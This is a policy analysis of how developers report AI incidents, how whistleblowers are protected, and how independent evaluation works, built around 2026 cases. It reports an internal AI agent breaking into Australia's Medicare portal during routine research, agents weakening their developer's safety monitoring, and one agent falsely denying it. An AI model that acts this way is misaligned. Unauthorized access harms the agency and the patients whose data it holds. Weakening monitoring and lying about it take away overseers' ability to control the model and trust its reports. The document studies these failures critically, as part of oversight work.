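OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into the Medicare portal run by the agency Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

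By August 12, OpenAI's security team had reviewed billions of past runs and recorded the breach. The company emailed Services Australia on September 10. Staff there saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard on September 19. Of the 92 days the whole process took, 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, 29 more before it told anyone in Australia, and nine inside the Australian government.

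Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also described the Medicare breach in a speech at the UN and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

The three reporting deadlines would have made less difference than they seem to promise:

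| Rule | Report due, counting from August 12 | Days before OpenAI's email | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | August 15 | 26 | No. It was not yet in force, and the harm was probably too small |
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 17 | 24 | Unclear, since the portal was outside Europe |
| SB 53 | August 27 | 14 | Probably not, because the harm was too small |

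Even the 72-hour deadline would have removed only 26 of the 92 days, because it runs from when the company learns of the incident. The first 54 days resulted from a monitoring failure, which a reporting deadline can't fix. None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

OpenAI's email was also a weak warning. The company sent it at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for tips from the public, called the problem a "security vulnerability", and wrote that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. A phone call to the agency's head of information security would probably have saved several days.

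A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee prompt reporting. Services Australia has to notify the national privacy regulator of serious data breaches, but an audit found that the agency took 50 days or more to do so in 117 of 165 cases (71%), according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

Once known, the breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and it seems to have strengthened the case for the AI safety law the government wants to introduce in 2027. A prompt report might have done more. The agent broke in about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, while doing ordinary research, so nobody could have explained its behavior as part of a hacking test.

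### OpenAI starts publishing its cases

OpenAI published its framework for disclosing misaligned behavior on September 16, six days after it emailed Services Australia. By October 16 it had published 19 cases, most from May or June, Fortune reported. That was too late to help anyone affected by those incidents, but other developers can now look for the same behavior in their own agents. OpenAI still chooses which cases to publish, so the number doesn't show how common such behavior is.

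On October 20, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. That case is closer than the Medicare breach to California's definition of a critical safety incident, because a model deceived its developer about a safety control. OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The law requires a report only if the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, which is hard to judge without an explanation.

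### Employees who go to the authorities

An employee whose company doesn't act on a warning can report to a public authority. LawAI explains that California protects any employee from retaliation for reporting a suspected violation of the law, including a developer's failure to report an incident or follow its own safety framework. If a danger breaks no law, only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report it, and the danger must meet the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

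If one of OpenAI's on-call staff had called the state attorney general on June 27, the employee would have had a weak claim to legal protection. Agents were moving through the company's network, but OpenAI had broken no obvious law and nobody could point to a likely catastrophe. If OpenAI now added its 30-minute rule to its published framework as a firm requirement, any employee in California could safely report a team that ignored it.

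SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behavior. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliating, but the employee can also sue for damages. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company is doing something dangerous but legal, so an employee's report about a misbehaving agent is unlikely to get it stopped that day.

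New York's final AI safety law omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the EU, employees whose contracts fall under EU law were due to gain enforceable protection in August 2026, and the AI Office accepts reports through an online tool.

The US appears to have no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it does not appear to have passed by early December 2026. Existing federal protections mostly cover people who report illegal conduct, such as misleading investors, so they do little for someone whose employer is taking a dangerous but legal risk.

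### What evaluators found at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can compare what a company publishes with what it knows. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, its threshold for automated research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR also read the private version, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

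METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". That wording was not false, but it understated how close the company was to its threshold. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

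The public cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

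It is hard to know how much METR's finding changed. METR published it on November 5. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic was already close to making it and had to avoid misleading investors.

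METR may have had more influence on Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February. It criticized the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR then wrote a second review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make.

### How independent the Hugging Face investigation was

The company under review sets many of the terms. These differed considerably among METR's investigation at OpenAI, its November work at Anthropic and a smaller study by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*:

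| Subject | What METR could examine | The company's power over the text | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI, August) | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board | Could redact non-public information | Nothing important, except where METR noted it |
| Misalignment risk (Anthropic, October) | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact anything or veto publication | Nothing |
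| Speed of AI research (Anthropic, November) | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

Evaluators with more access may therefore be able to publish a smaller share of what they learn. A company's right to veto reviews is a serious weakness even if the company doesn't use it, because readers never see blocked reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, since Anthropic has announced a new arrangement for independent evaluators.

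Some critics argued that nobody should call the Hugging Face investigation independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed the questions and could edit the text, and METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back. A month earlier, METR had set out what a thorough investigation needs, including the ability to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR could not run the research model behind most of the attack.

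The agreed list also left out three of METR's own questions: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. At OpenAI's request, METR added a question about whether the hacking test itself had contributed. The answer is worth knowing, but it could also make the incident look like a problem with one test.

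METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, mostly to have AI agents analyze the transcripts. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned relying on AI could weaken their findings.

METR acknowledged in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. Disclosing this voluntarily makes METR more credible in one respect, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

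OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for the investigators. It invited them back twice after their early drafts raised questions about the data, and it supplied a much fuller set of transcripts. In this case, outside pressure clearly led to the company's response, although the response improved the investigation rather than the safety of the tests.

### Letters and resignations

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focused on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after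 other routes had failed.

OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from such contracts the month before, after press reports about them, so the letter did not cause that change. California enacted SB 53, with its anonymous internal channel, 15 months after the letter. The channel resembles one of the letter's demands, but that doesn't prove lawmakers acted because of the letter.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 28, 2026, is a weaker test of dissent, because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and employees risk much less when their bosses have signed too. OpenAI had slowed some of its training by mid-August, and in September the heads of several developers endorsed a slower pace. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week before the statement, and the attack explains OpenAI's slowdown at least as well as the statement does.

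Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was a more personal protest. Resigning makes a warning more credible because the employee gives up a salary, and perhaps shares in a company that is about to go public. But the company loses someone who might have noticed the next problem, and the former employee can no longer see new evidence. Anthropic delayed training its next model two months after Coxon resigned, but Amodei had publicly called for a slower pace in the same month as the resignation, so any separate effect of the resignation can't be measured.

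### Whether exposure makes companies more secretive

People who expect outsiders to read their messages may write less down. The Australian documents showed that government staff had worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before they were ready, and those staff may phone next time instead. OpenAI's executives have a similar reason to avoid replying in writing, since their answer to two worried employees appeared in a newspaper.

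Suppose a company has 100 safety problems in a year. Staff record 80 of them, and outsiders see 20 of those records. If a new rule opens every record to outsiders and staff respond by recording only 40 problems, outsiders see twice as many records as before, but the company has half as many. Staff need those records too. On July 5, OpenAI's responders apparently didn't know what their colleagues had learned about the same server eight days earlier.

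Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring records and limiting who sees them. Under the EU code, developers must analyze the root cause of a serious incident and keep the documentation for at least five years. California keeps incident reports confidential. This should make companies more candid with the state, but it also prevents the public from using the reports to press companies to act.

Public exposure may also make companies less willing to let investigators in. A developer that gives METR access risks a long public account of its agents' worst behavior, which it would avoid by refusing. Staff may become more cautious too, because OpenAI's technical contact for METR says the company fired him over how he communicated with METR.

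Compulsory evaluation would remove much of this problem, because evaluators would no longer need an invitation. The EU code already calls for independent outside evaluation of most new frontier models, with adequate access and a recommended minimum of 20 business days. New York dropped outside audits from its final law. A company forced to admit evaluators might give them only what the law required, whereas OpenAI gave METR more data than it had first planned to. A legal minimum would still help, because developers with something to hide are the least likely to invite evaluators.
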